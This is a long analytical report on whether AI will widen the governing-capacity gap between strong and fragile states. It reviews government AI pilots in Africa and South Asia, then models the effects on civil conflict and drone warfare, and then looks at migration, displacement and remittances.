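Large facilities gained 36%, while small ones showed no significant gain. On a field visit, the team found a small health post closed two days in a row, and better deliveries can't help patients when a facility is closed. But clinics that had run out of stock before the trial gained 32%, so the tool reached many of the worst-served places.

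### Two algorithms in Senegal's tax office

Senegal shows more clearly when AI helps officials, because researchers there tried an algorithm on two different tax jobs and got opposite results.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared tax audits chosen by inspectors with audits chosen by an algorithm that scored firms for risk using transparent rules. Each chose half of a year's audits. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and those audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

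In another version of the paper, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The lower figure also appears in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), whose results World Bank staff have reproduced. Both versions report a shortfall.

The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and poor data. An inspector may know that a trader's warehouse is always full, which tax returns don't record. A risk score is much simpler than current AI, but the researchers estimated that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately with the same data.

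The second job was valuing buildings for the property tax. Officials typically visit a property and judge its worth by eye. In the trial, they entered its features into a model that predicted its value. J-PAL reports that this enlarged the tax base, raised revenue and made the tax fairer, because officials had been undervaluing expensive properties. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, trace the officials' errors to limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. Taxpayers who faced the same bill did not care whether an algorithm had set it.

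A building's size and materials predict much of its value, and an official with no training in valuation may not know how to weigh them. AI closed the gap where the data contained information that officials lacked, but in the audits the officials knew things that were missing from the data. An analyst can ask which situation applies to a proposed project before anyone buys the software.

### Finding the poor by phone

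An aid programme for the poor must first identify who is poor. Few people in poor countries have a recorded income, so governments often send surveyors to list each household's possessions and estimate its income from the list. This method, called a proxy means test, is slow and expensive, and it misses many poor households. Phone records offer a quicker way to estimate wealth, because patterns of calls and payments vary with it.

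During the pandemic in 2020, Togo's emergency programme, Novissi, paid people about $10 every two weeks by mobile money. The government had no register of poor households and its last census dated from 2011, so it first used the voter roll to pick informal workers around the capital. To reach poorer people in the countryside, it worked with Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, who described the work in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

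The researchers first used satellite images to estimate wealth and identify the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, matched the answers to their phone records and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. The model ranked subscribers in those cantons, and the money went to the poorest 29%, the most the budget could cover.

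The phone method wrongly excluded 53% of the people it was meant to reach, compared with 59% to 78% for the alternatives Togo could have used at the time. It made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than choosing whole districts or cantons, but 9% to 35% more than methods that need a full household register, which Togo didn't have. The table gives these results as the share of the target group each method reached, with Bangladesh for comparison.

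| | Chance | Phone records | Best choice of whole areas | Proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, rural programme | 30% | 47% | 39% | No data |
| Togo, simulated national programme | 29% | 50% | 48% | 63% |
| Bangladesh | 21% | 32% | Not compared | 52% |

Even in its best setting, the method missed half of the poorest people, and it could not pay anyone without access to a phone. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10% to 14%, which cancelled most of the method's advantage over choosing whole areas. A government that wants to reuse the method therefore has to pay for a new survey every year or so.

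Results from Afghanistan were more mixed. Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023), in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, tested whether phone records could pick out the very poor households that an existing anti-poverty programme had already identified. The records did nearly as well as surveys of wealth or spending, and combining them with the surveys worked better than using either alone. The test used past data and covered only households whose phone records the researchers could get.

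The hardest test was in Bangladesh. For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) obtained records from all the major phone companies and surveyed the spending of 5,000 households. The programme had $300 each for the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households. The phone method found 32% of them and a proxy means test found 52%, while a lottery would have found 21%. Phone use was only weakly related to poverty. Some poor households had no SIM card or kept changing numbers, and the researchers could not match 6% of all households to any phone record. Only 45% of households thought the phone method was fair.

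Phone targeting was plainly less accurate than survey-based methods, although GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the programme with the government, reported that it "matched survey-based methods" at lower cost. The claim about cost has more support. According to *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, phone targeting can be better value when a programme has little money for each household it must screen, and it would suit up to 30% of countries' programmes.

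On the Bangladeshi figures, the proxy means test gets more money to the poor than the phone method unless surveying uses more than about 38% of the budget (1 − 32/52). The transfers came to $6.6 million, or about $62 for every household screened, so the phone method would have done better only if the survey had cost more than about $24 per household. This assumes that phone data are free, which favours the phone method.

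Phone targeting therefore suits emergencies in states that have no register, where it can be very useful because surveyors might take months. It is a poor substitute for a register once the emergency is over.

### When advice helps the strong

The tools in Sierra Leone and for Senegal's property tax gave officials a figure to use, whereas a chatbot gives advice that the user has to judge.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. Over five months the adviser made no difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15% to 20%, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost 8% to 10%, depending on the version of the paper. In the later version, the researchers traced the difference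 to which suggestions the owners chose to follow.

If officials behave like these entrepreneurs, AI advice will help a well-run ministry and may harm a badly run one. A Nigerian trial provides similar evidence. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that health workers liked the AI's feedback on their patients but were poor at telling good advice from bad. In Kenyan clinics, a similar tool improved record keeping and adherence to guidelines but did not significantly improve patients' outcomes.

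*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found the reverse among more than 5,000 customer-support agents. The least skilled gained most from an AI assistant, and the best gained little. Support agents handle similar problems many times a day and soon learn whether an answer worked, whereas a shopkeeper deciding whether to cut prices may never learn if the choice was right. Both results would make sense if AI advice helps the least skilled most on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and helps people with good judgement most on other tasks.

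Government work includes both. A clerk who processes passport applications is more like the support agent, and a district officer who decides which road to repair is more like the shopkeeper. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, so users have less bad advice to filter out. Nobody has yet repeated the Kenyan experiment with officials, so we don't know how much of the pattern still holds.

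### Objections to the trials

Few of these trials continue after the researchers leave. The evidence is thin even in health, the most studied field. In March 2026 researchers screened more than 280,000 papers and found nearly 10,000 on AI in health care. Only 17 measured how AI for frontline staff in poor settings affected patients' health or the quality or cost of care. Small published pilots also tend to overstate the average effect, because disappointing ones attract less attention.

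Sierra Leone again provides the best evidence that weak states can catch up. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI*, the government now fully owns its AI tool for health care logistics. Local officials had feared that the tool would take their jobs or that they would be blamed for mistakes. The team spent weeks on training and designed the application to look like the spreadsheet officials already used. The software retrains itself each quarter, but somebody will still have to repair it when DHIS2 changes. An AI agent might be able to do that, but no trial has tested it.

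Errors are also harder to contest where courts are weak. Senegal's valuation model overvalued the cheapest properties, so some of the poorest owners, who are the least likely to appeal, would have received bills that were too high. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a case in Buenos Aires where working courts exposed and ruled against misuse. The police were allowed to use facial recognition only to search for listed fugitives. Campaigners sued, and court-ordered examinations found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2022. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit of a working AI system anywhere in Sub-Saharan Africa.

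But officials make mistakes too, and citizens of weak states can rarely contest those either. An algorithm's errors at least follow a pattern that researchers can find, as they did with the cheap properties in Senegal, and a corrected model would then treat everyone better at once. That only helps if the government lets researchers check the algorithm and acts on what they find.

The third objection is that reliance on outside systems may weaken the civil service. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws this idea from Chinese history. Emperors kept the final say, but whoever controlled which papers reached them could gain much of the real power. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as fast messengers for military orders, and in time the eunuchs decided which reports got attention. Niu argues that AI that searches files and drafts decisions could put officials in the emperor's position, because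 approving a polished draft is easier than checking the record behind it.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with higher state capacity had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu thinks capable bureaucracies may be absorbing failures out of public view, but they may just have fewer failures, so the theory is more useful than the test.

An office that never had a forecaster has less skill to lose to a new tool, but it may still have some. Sierra Leone's district pharmacists often corrected the old spreadsheet by hand, using what they knew about their clinics. During the trial of the new tool, the overlap between its allocations and the final ones was between 0.89 and 1, where 1 means that officials changed nothing. They may have agreed with the tool, or they may have stopped checking. The agency could find out at little cost by asking pharmacists once a year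 to forecast a few clinics' needs before they see the tool's figures. If their forecasts get worse every year, the government is losing the ability to notice when the tool is wrong.

### What to demand before calling a pilot catching up

An analyst should first ask what the pilot was compared with, since almost any tool looks good when the alternative is nothing. A fair test compares it with the best low-cost alternative, such as the inspectors' own choices in Senegal or simple rotation in Kenya. GiveDirectly's summary shows why the analyst should also look for the underlying figures.

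A test of whether weak states can catch up should measure something the government exists to do, such as collecting tax, settling cases or treating patients, rather than the number of forecasts made, officials trained or properties photographed. The measurements should come from someone other than the supplier, and the results should cover the weakest districts separately.

Pilots most often fail the requirement that their results last. A reasonable minimum is two years of results after the researchers leave, with the running costs in the national budget and local staff who have retrained the model at least once. Sierra Leone's tool may well pass, because it costs very little to run, but nobody has published the figures since 2023.

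Testing for catch-up also requires a comparison with a strong state, which none of these trials includes. In some services, strong states have almost no room left to improve. If the 19% gain in Sierra Leone applied to the 58% of medicine requests that the agency used to fill, the agency would fill about 69%, a gain of 11 percentage points. A country that already fills 95% can gain five points at most, so better medicine supply would almost certainly narrow the gap. Tax revenue has no such ceiling. If AI raises revenue by 10% in a weak state and by 15% in a strong one, the weak state falls further behind.

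The Kenyan courts' trial of the full algorithm could meet more of these demands than most trials. It randomises groups of courts that share mediators, compares the algorithm with a simple fair rule, and runs on a system the judiciary already uses every day. If the algorithm raises settlement rates, and they stay up after the World Bank team leaves, that will be strong evidence that AI can make a lasting difference inside a weaker administration.

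## Judging the effect on conflict

A wider gap between strong and fragile states would not by itself cause more wars. The balance of power between a strong state and a fragile one matters, as does the balance between a fragile government and the armed groups inside its borders, and arguments about AI and conflict often confuse the two. AI could leave South Sudan further behind the United States while making its government either stronger or weaker against its rebels.

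### Why weak governments face more civil wars

For civil war, the balance of power between a government and its domestic opponents matters most. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003) covers 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, a period in which civil wars killed about five times as many people as wars between states. Most of the civil wars were insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases. The rebels often number in the hundreds or low thousands, so even a poor army could destroy them if it knew who and where they were.

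Rebels survive by hiding and by threatening villagers who might inform on them. Competent police and officials in the countryside give a government a good chance of finding rebels early. Governments that lack such staff often punish whole districts, which drives more people to the rebels.

Fearon and Laitin use income per person as a rough measure of a state's strength. A country at the tenth percentile of income had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within ten years, compared with 11% at the median and 1% at the ninetieth percentile. Among countries with similar incomes, ethnic and religious diversity made no clear difference to the risk.

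Income is a crude measure of governing capacity. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* objects that studies of "state weakness" actually find links between war and things like income. Fearon and Laitin accept that low income also makes it easier to recruit young men as fighters, but they think weak policing matters more. One reason is that the share of young men in the population predicts war less well than income does, though they don't regard this as conclusive. If recruitment matters more than they think, AI that improves policing would prevent fewer wars, and AI's effect on jobs would matter more.

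### A contest between a government and its rebels

A simple model shows how the two balances can diverge. Suppose the government's chance of prevailing is G/(G + R), where G is its strength and R is the rebels' strength. If G is 10 and R is 2, the chance is 0.83. If AI then doubles the government's strength to 20 and triples the rebels' to 6, the chance falls to 0.77 (20/26).

The formula includes no other country, so the government's chance at home would still be 0.77 even if a strong state had become ten times stronger over the same years. If AI had raised the rebels' strength by only 50%, the chance would have risen to 0.87 (20/23), although the gap with the strong state would have widened just as much.

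Rebels could plausibly gain more from AI than governments, because a government needs records, trained staff and working courts to get much from it, while a rebel band needs only a few working weapons. But governments have more money and can buy whole systems from abroad. The model also leaves out how long the fighting lasts and how many people it kills.

### When a shift in power starts a war

A weaker government can still avoid war. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so some settlement would normally leave both better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fail to reach one when power is shifting quickly. The side gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it can demand better ones.

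Suppose rebels have a 40% chance of winning control of a region now, but only 20% next year, when the government's new drones arrive. A war would destroy 10% of the region's value. If the rebels fight now, they can expect 36% of that value (0.4 × 0.9). If they wait, the government could expect 72% from fighting next year (0.8 × 0.9). It would accept no less in a deal, so the rebels could get at most 28%. They therefore attack now, even though both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the rebels 40% to a war.

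In Powell's model, patient opponents go to war when the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. Here the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which exceeds the 0.1 that war destroys, so the model predicts war. If war destroyed 20% of the region's value, the rebels would do better to wait. The fall from 0.83 to 0.77 in the earlier contest would lead to war only if fighting destroyed less than about 6% of what was at stake.

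Few shifts in power are large and fast enough to prompt a preventive attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic growth hardly ever produces one. A delivery of weapons or targeting software could, and the most dangerous months may be those between its announcement and its arrival.

### What mobile phones did to violence

Mobile phones are a useful precedent because governments and rebels got them at about the same time. Rebels can use them to coordinate attacks, and villagers can use them to report rebels to the army without being seen. The two best-known studies found opposite effects.

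In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared phone coverage in 2007 with organised violence in 2008. Without coverage, an otherwise average square had about a 1% chance of violence. Coverage raised that by about half a percentage point in the simplest model and by one to three points in others.

*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) tracked new phone towers and insurgent attacks in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. Attacks fell by about 40% of their average level in areas that gained coverage. Towers that only added capacity where people already had a signal had no such effect, which supports the view that coverage itself caused the fall.

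Part of the disagreement may come from the African data. Journalists hear about a larger share of attacks in places with phone coverage, so coverage could raise the number of recorded attacks without causing any. Shapiro and Weidmann think the true African effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect was weaker far from capital cities, where reporting bias should have made it look stronger.

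Both results could also be right. In Iraq, American forces could trace calls and act on a tip within hours or days, while many African governments lacked the means to use what villagers told them. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, from *Coordination and security*, phones reduce violence when the government gains more from information than the rebels gain from coordination. They warn that the model does not suit wars against low-capacity states, such as the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The precedent is therefore discouraging for the most fragile governments, which least resemble the Iraqi case.

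Rebels' opinions of a technology are a poor guide to its effect. Insurgents in Iraq threatened phone companies that were slow to build towers, yet the towers reduced insurgent attacks. The Taliban, by contrast, attacked towers and ordered companies to switch them off at night.

### Drones on both sides

Armed groups have taken up drones quickly. *AI & drone warfare reshape global conflict, index says* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the Global Peace Index, an annual ranking by the Institute for Economics & Peace, counts 565 armed groups, including criminal cartels, that carried out drone attacks between 2018 and 2025. The total is weak evidence about the Sahel in particular, because it covers the whole world and gives the same weight to a group that dropped one grenade as to one that flies drones every day.

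Many of these weapons probably contain little AI, because a person can steer a cheap drone by hand. AI matters more when a drone can find its target without a radio link, because jamming that link is one of the main defences against drones. According to the index, autonomous systems in Ukraine already attack without an operator. If these systems become cheap, rebels may gain more from them than a government with many roads, barracks and offices to protect.

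Fragile governments have drones too, often larger ones. According to Tombe and Kilungu's *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Ethiopia used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones against rebels in Tigray in 2020, and Mali used them against separatists in Kidal in 2024. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use drones against each other and against civilians.

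These drones have not brought lasting peace. Mali still had more than three separate conflicts in 2025. Diarra (2026) reports in *Drone Strike Injures Civilians in Ethiopia* that a drone hit a vehicle in Tigray in November 2026, reportedly injuring four civilians, and that another strike followed three days later at Badme. This is only weak evidence that drones don't help the governments, because they might have done worse without them.

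### What the conflict counts show

The number of armed conflicts involving a state reached 65 in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to an announcement from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP, 2026). The table combines the announcement's figures with those in *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo report that uses the same data.

| Violence in 2025 | Number | Deaths | Change from 2024 |
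|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts involving at least one state | 65, in 35 countries | About 153,000 | More conflicts, in more countries |
| Conflicts between armed groups | 75 | About 14,500 | Down from 79 conflicts |
| Deliberate attacks on civilians | 55 perpetrators | About 76,500 | Deaths up more than fivefold |

These totals don't show that fragile states are falling behind. Russia's war with Ukraine caused about 62% of all battle deaths, and the OECD puts both countries in its medium-to-low fragility class. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, twice as many as in 2024. Sudan is stronger evidence for the concern about fragile states. Massacres there after paramilitaries took the city of El Fasher were the main reason for the rise in civilian deaths.

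The number of conflicts can also reach a record without wars starting more often, if fewer end than begin. Fearon and Laitin found that from 1945 to 1999 about 2.2 civil wars began and about 1.8 ended each year, so the number under way kept growing although the rate of new wars showed no trend. Wars may have become even harder to end since then. According to the Global Peace Index, 23% of conflicts in the 1970s ended with a peace agreement, but only 4% have done so over the past ten years.

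An analyst should count new wars separately from continuing ones. New civil wars are so rare, at about two a year for every 100 countries, that a rise from three to four in one year could easily be chance. Comparisons should also stay within one source, because the Global Peace Index lists 61 active conflicts and Uppsala lists 65.

### How a wider gap between states could lead to conflict

The gap between states can still affect a civil war when a strong state gets involved. A government that can send drones instead of soldiers risks fewer of its own people, so it may join wars it would have avoided before. Salivio reports that 103 countries took part in conflicts abroad in the latest index, compared with 59 in 2008. That rise began long before today's AI, so AI can explain at most part of it.

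Outside help for a government may prevent war. Until the late 1980s, France was ready to send troops to protect friendly rulers in its former African colonies. Fearon and Laitin report that before 1990, three civil wars began in the 16 former French colonies south of the Sahara, or 0.65 per 100 country-years. In the region's other 25 states, 17 began, or 2.4 per 100. Three wars are a small number to generalise from. The rulers France protected were also often dictators.

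If rival powers arm both sides, the conflict becomes a proxy war. Suppose that in the earlier contest, one patron adds 10 to the government's strength of 20 and another adds 3 to the rebels' 6. The government's chance of winning is still 0.77 (30/39), but both sides can now do more damage, and neither has a new reason to give in. Some groups can also buy arms without a patron. The Rapid Support Forces, for example, help pay for their war with gold, of which they produced about $860 million worth in 2024.

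#### Depending on a patron's systems

A government that relies on a foreign supplier for targeting and surveillance can suddenly lose much of its strength. Suppose a government has a strength of 10, a patron's AI systems add 20, and the rebels have 6. If the government's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, that chance is 0.83 (30/36) while the systems work and 0.63 (10/16) once the patron switches them off.

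If both sides see the cut-off coming, the government has a reason to attack while it still has the systems. Under Powell's condition, a shift this large would cause war if fighting destroyed less than about 17% of what was at stake. A cut-off can come within days, as it did for users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Contracts for military systems may be firmer, but they offer little protection to a government that has fallen out with its patron.

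Newly independent states are a rough historical parallel. Fearon and Laitin estimate that the odds of civil war were more than five times higher in a state's first two years of independence than in other years. They attribute this to the loss of the imperial power's backing and to new, untested armed forces.

#### Peace through repression

AI could also reduce open conflict by making it harder to organise against a ruler, as police AI appears to have done in China. Fearon and Laitin found that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features had about 68% higher odds of civil war than full autocracies. They suspect that many of these mixed regimes are too weak to crush a rebellion early. A ruler who used AI to tighten control might therefore face fewer wars, but the tighter control would seriously harm citizens.

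Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024 show some of that harm. Tombe and Kilungu describe a government-ordered internet shutdown and networks of accounts that spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images. Kenya's human rights commission recorded 82 detentions, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. Protesters also used AI, including a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause.

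Conflict counts miss most repression. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts government killings of civilians but not detentions. Those killings rose to almost 5,900 in 2025, partly because of violence after Tanzania's election. The period before a ruler's control is complete may also be dangerous, because opponents who expect surveillance to improve have a reason to rebel before it does.

### AI in mediation and early warning

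Peacemakers also use AI. Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes*, a report for Sweden's Folke Bernadotte Academy, describe tools that sort news and social media to map a conflict's actors and grievances, translate during talks, and watch for ceasefire violations in places human observers can't reach. They say the tools should support political judgement, not replace it. There is little measured evidence yet that the tools make agreements more likely or longer-lasting, and the report's writers call for more empirical research on technology in peace processes.

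Powell's argument suggests that better analysis can prevent a war that would start because one side misjudges the other. It probably does little to end a long civil war, because fighters usually understand their opponents well after a few years but still lack a reason to trust their promises. Ceasefire monitoring addresses that problem more directly because it can expose cheating early, but it only works if somebody is willing to punish the side that cheats.

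Early-warning systems, which forecast where violence will break out, can raise mostly false alarms even when they are fairly accurate, because outbreaks are rare. If civil war broke out in 3 of 160 countries in a year, a model that caught 80% of outbreaks and wrongly flagged 10% of the other countries would raise about 18 alarms, and only two or three would be right. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of the other countries, more than half of its warnings would still be wrong.

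Such a model could still be useful if the response to a false alarm is inexpensive, such as sending a mediator. It should at least predict conflict better than a simple list of poor countries with recent violence, which costs almost nothing to make. Even a correct warning achieves little if no one is able to respond.

### Telling the routes apart in the data

Several of these routes could operate in the same country, but they leave different traces.

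| Route to conflict or repression | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels gain more from AI than the government | Rebels carry out a growing share of drone attacks, and the government loses roads and district offices | The government retakes territory as both sides adopt AI |
| Cheaper intervention | More foreign strikes with few foreign troops on the ground | Countries without advanced drones intervene more often too |
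| Proxy war | Rival powers supply both sides, and the war goes on without either gaining ground | The groups pay for their own weapons |
| Dependence on a patron | Attacks jump soon after a contract or licence ends | Attacks were already rising before it ended |
| Stable repression | Few battle deaths, but more detentions, disappearances and internet shutdowns | Detentions fall along with battle deaths |

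The first row doesn't depend on a gap between states. To separate it from the others, an analyst can compare civil wars that have foreign involvement with those that don't. If new wars become more common mainly where no foreign power is involved, the domestic balance of power is the more likely cause. If they become more common mainly where foreign powers supply the weapons, the gap between states probably matters more.

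Reporting bias could distort any of these comparisons, as it may have done in the African phone study. People film drone strikes and post them online, so recorded strikes may rise faster than actual ones. Death counts, satellite images of damage and lists of district offices that still open each week are harder to inflate in this way. The office lists are especially useful because they measure the government's reach into the countryside, which income only approximates.

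## Judging the effect on migration

Wars drive people from their homes, so any effect AI has on conflict will also change migration. But most people who flee stay close to home, and many migrants who reach rich countries came to find work. A wider gap in governing capacity could increase flight from war and reduce migration to rich countries for work.

### Flight from violence and failing states

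At the end of June 2026, violence and persecution had displaced 118.2 million people, according to UNHCR's *Figures at a glance*. Of these, 69.4 million were still in their own countries. Among refugees, 65% were in a country neighbouring their own and 71% were in a low- or middle-income country.

Newly displaced people are even more likely to stay close to home. In the first half of 2026, 4.5 million people fled within their own countries and 1.4 million fled abroad, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, fighting newly displaced 1.7 million people inside the country, while 78,100 crossed a border.

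Other weak states therefore face the pressure first. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that the least developed countries hosted 9.4 million refugees at the end of 2025, or 26% of the total. Uganda had 1.9 million and Chad 1.5 million. These governments have to register the newcomers and find them schools and clinics, often for a long time, since 70% of refugees have been in exile for at least five years. Rich countries relieve little of this pressure. They took in 81,800 refugees through resettlement and sponsorship in 2025, under 3% of the 2.9 million people UNHCR estimated to need resettlement.

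The OECD calculates that almost four-fifths of displaced people come from its 61 most fragile contexts. This is partly because the OECD's fragility score includes violence, which also displaces people. A fairly capable state can also produce millions of refugees when a stronger one invades it, as happened in Ukraine, one of the six countries that most refugees come from.

The number of displaced people fell by 5.4 million in 2025, the first drop in a decade, mainly because 14.7 million people went home. Many returned to places that were still unsafe, so a fall in the total does not prove recovery.

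### Bad government and the wish to leave

Poor public services also make people want to move. *The multi-level determinants of international migration aspirations in 25 communities* (Hagen-Zanker, Carling and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with more than 13,000 people aged 18 to 39 in ten countries, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Nigeria. About 22% had seriously considered moving abroad in the past year, wanted to go within five years and would take the chance if it came.

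Each extra point of discontent with local schools and clinics, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points in that share, and each extra point of distrust in institutions with a rise of 0.7 points. But a community one point poorer on a similar scale had a share about 7 percentage points lower.

Suppose AI improved clinics and schools by one point in a poor town and also reduced the town's poverty by one point. If the survey's associations were causal, the better services would reduce the share of people who want to migrate by about 1 point, and the drop in poverty would raise it by about 7. The survey can't show that the associations are causal, and it measures who wants to leave, which is weak evidence of who actually does.

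Data on actual moves show a similar pattern. Bergh, Mirkina and Nilsson (2015), in *Pushed by Poverty or by Institutions?*, studied flows between 189 countries from 1990 to 2010. After allowing for income, they found that more people left countries with worse institutions, while absolute poverty held people back. Poverty was a weaker barrier to movement between countries outside the OECD, probably because such moves cost less. More people may therefore leave a failing and impoverished state for neighbouring countries without many more going to Europe.

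### Why falling behind could reduce long-distance migration

Clemens (2020), in *The Emigration Life Cycle*, found that emigration from the poorest countries typically rises as they grow richer, though politicians often assume that growth would keep people at home. He used counts of migrants from 1960 to 2019 to follow each developing country over time. Emigration typically rose until income per person reached about $10,000, adjusted for local prices, and then fell. Below that level, a doubling of income went with a 35% rise in emigration overall and a 74% rise in emigration to rich countries.

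The pattern arises partly because, as countries grow, more people finish school and leave farming, and a large generation of young adults starts looking for work. Clemens found little sign that travel costs or visa barriers explain most of it.

A hypothetical country has an income of $1,500 per person, and 200,000 of its people live in rich countries. If its income doubles to $3,000, Clemens's average implies that the number living in rich countries would rise to about 348,000. If the country falls behind, with an income of only $2,000, the number would be about 249,000. On this evidence, falling behind would leave the country poorer, with about 100,000 fewer of its people in rich countries than if its income had doubled.

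Benček and Schneiderheinze (2024), in *Higher economic growth in poor countries, lower migration flows to the OECD*, dispute this. They found that, over periods of up to ten years, emigration to OECD countries fell as incomes rose, whatever a country's starting income. In a 2019 working paper, they argued that comparisons between rich and poor countries mislead because the poorest countries differ in other ways. For example, more of them are landlocked and fewer have colonial ties to an OECD country.

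That objection is weaker against Clemens's main result, which also compares each country with itself over time. The two sides differ more in the length of time they study, and Benček and Schneiderheinze accept that slow changes such as schooling could still raise migration in the long run. An analyst who expects a poor state to stagnate should probably forecast slightly more emigration to rich countries over the next few years and less over several decades. The short-term forecast is less certain because it rests on one data set.

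Stagnation is also different from collapse. In *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (2025), Clemens distinguishes development over decades from sudden crises, which can make emigration jump at any level of income.

### When officials and engineers leave

Migration can also widen the gap in governing capacity. *Governance quality and net migration flows* (Ariu, Docquier and Squicciarini, 2016) found that better-governed countries gain graduates through migration. A weak ministry that needs data engineers to make AI useful may be losing them to a country that already has plenty of them.

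Weak states may lose less from skilled emigration than it seems. Clemens points to the Philippines, where an expansion of American nursing visas between 2000 and 2007 led so many people to train that the country ended up with more nurses at home. Many weak states also can't employ the graduates they have, so closing the border wouldn't get a programmer into a tax office that has no budget to hire one. Among young graduates in the labour force, 55% in Mali and 45% in Yemen can find only part-time work or none.

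The Philippine case depended on nursing schools that could expand quickly, which few fragile states have. The most reliable sign of harm is a post that the government can fund but can't fill because the candidates have gone abroad.

### AI and the demand for migrants

Migration also depends on whether employers abroad want to hire migrants. Working-age populations are shrinking in many richer countries, and Kenny (2026), in *Emigration as a Growth Strategy*, expects this to increase demand for immigrants. In a 2025 review, Clemens calculates that without migration, Italy and South Korea will in 20 years have only 1.3 to 1.4 workers for each retired person.

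AI could reduce ageing countries' demand for foreign workers, but unevenly, because AI agents can take over far more office work than manual work. Such a country may recruit fewer foreign accountants while still competing for foreign carers. Cheap and capable robots would change this, and a forecast that runs to 2046 has to allow for them. Clemens thinks automation can boost growth only temporarily, because lasting growth needs a steady supply of people with new ideas. That argument is weaker now that AI does some of the research.

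Outsourced work is more exposed to AI because it is already done remotely. If a European firm replaces a foreign call centre with AI, the jobs disappear in a country where many workers have some education and savings. These workers can migrate more easily than subsistence farmers, so the losses could raise emigration from middle-income countries. The poorest states have fewer of these jobs to lose, but they would lose a possible route to growth.

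Job losses abroad would reach weak states through remittances, the money migrants send home. Remittances to low- and middle-income countries came to $685 billion in 2024, more than foreign direct investment and aid combined, according to Clemens's review. The OECD puts them at 4.3% of GDP in its 61 most fragile contexts in 2023, compared with 1.4% elsewhere. In six of the 61, they were above 20%.

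These figures measure dependence on remittances, so they don't directly show AI's effect, but they do show which countries would suffer most. If AI cut migrants' earnings enough to reduce remittances by 10%, the fragile group would lose about 0.4% of GDP and the others 0.14%. A country where remittances are 20% of GDP would lose 2%. For comparison, the median government in extreme fragility collects 8.7% of GDP in tax.

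Lower remittances might also reduce later migration. In the survey by Hagen-Zanker and colleagues, people whose households had received money from abroad in the past year were 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a firm wish to leave.

Economists disagree about whether less migration would hurt the countries of origin. Clemens cites an estimate that emigration raises income per person in low-income countries by 6.7%. In *When more migrants stay home*, Hernandez, Escalante and Aragie (2026) project that Guatemala's economy would grow faster if fewer people left and more returned. Both could be true, because a country with more workers usually produces more in total even if each household is no better off.

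### Systems that receive people

AI could help governments cope with arrivals by translating interviews, sorting documents and checking identities. The number of people waiting for an asylum decision rose by 645,300 in 2025 to almost 9 million, then fell to 8.6 million by mid-2026. Faster paperwork would shorten that queue only if governments had enough officials to decide cases and enough judges to hear appeals.

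Rich states can automate this work sooner, but some of their attempts have failed. In August 2020 the British Home Office scrapped software that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly according to nationality, after two campaign groups challenged it in court. The groups argued that the tool reinforced itself, because nationalities with more refusals received closer scrutiny, which led to more refusals. Checking only whether the software agreed with past decisions would have missed this. A better test is to have officials decide a random sample of applications without seeing the risk rating, then compare those decisions with ones made using it.

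Restrictive policies can also shift migrants from legal to irregular channels, according to evidence cited by Benček and Schneiderheinze. A fall in visa applications or recorded crossings after a government installs new technology may therefore mean that people have found another way in.

In weaker host states, better identity systems mostly change the count. UNHCR attributes much of a recent rise in the figures for people fleeing Myanmar to Bangladesh's improved biometric enrolment of Rohingya, some of whom had arrived years earlier. In Lebanon, digital identity checks helped the UN agency for Palestine refugees to separate those who live there from those who are merely registered. Its figure dropped from 486,300 to 228,300, although nothing like that number had left during the year. (What a government may later do with such data is a separate danger.)

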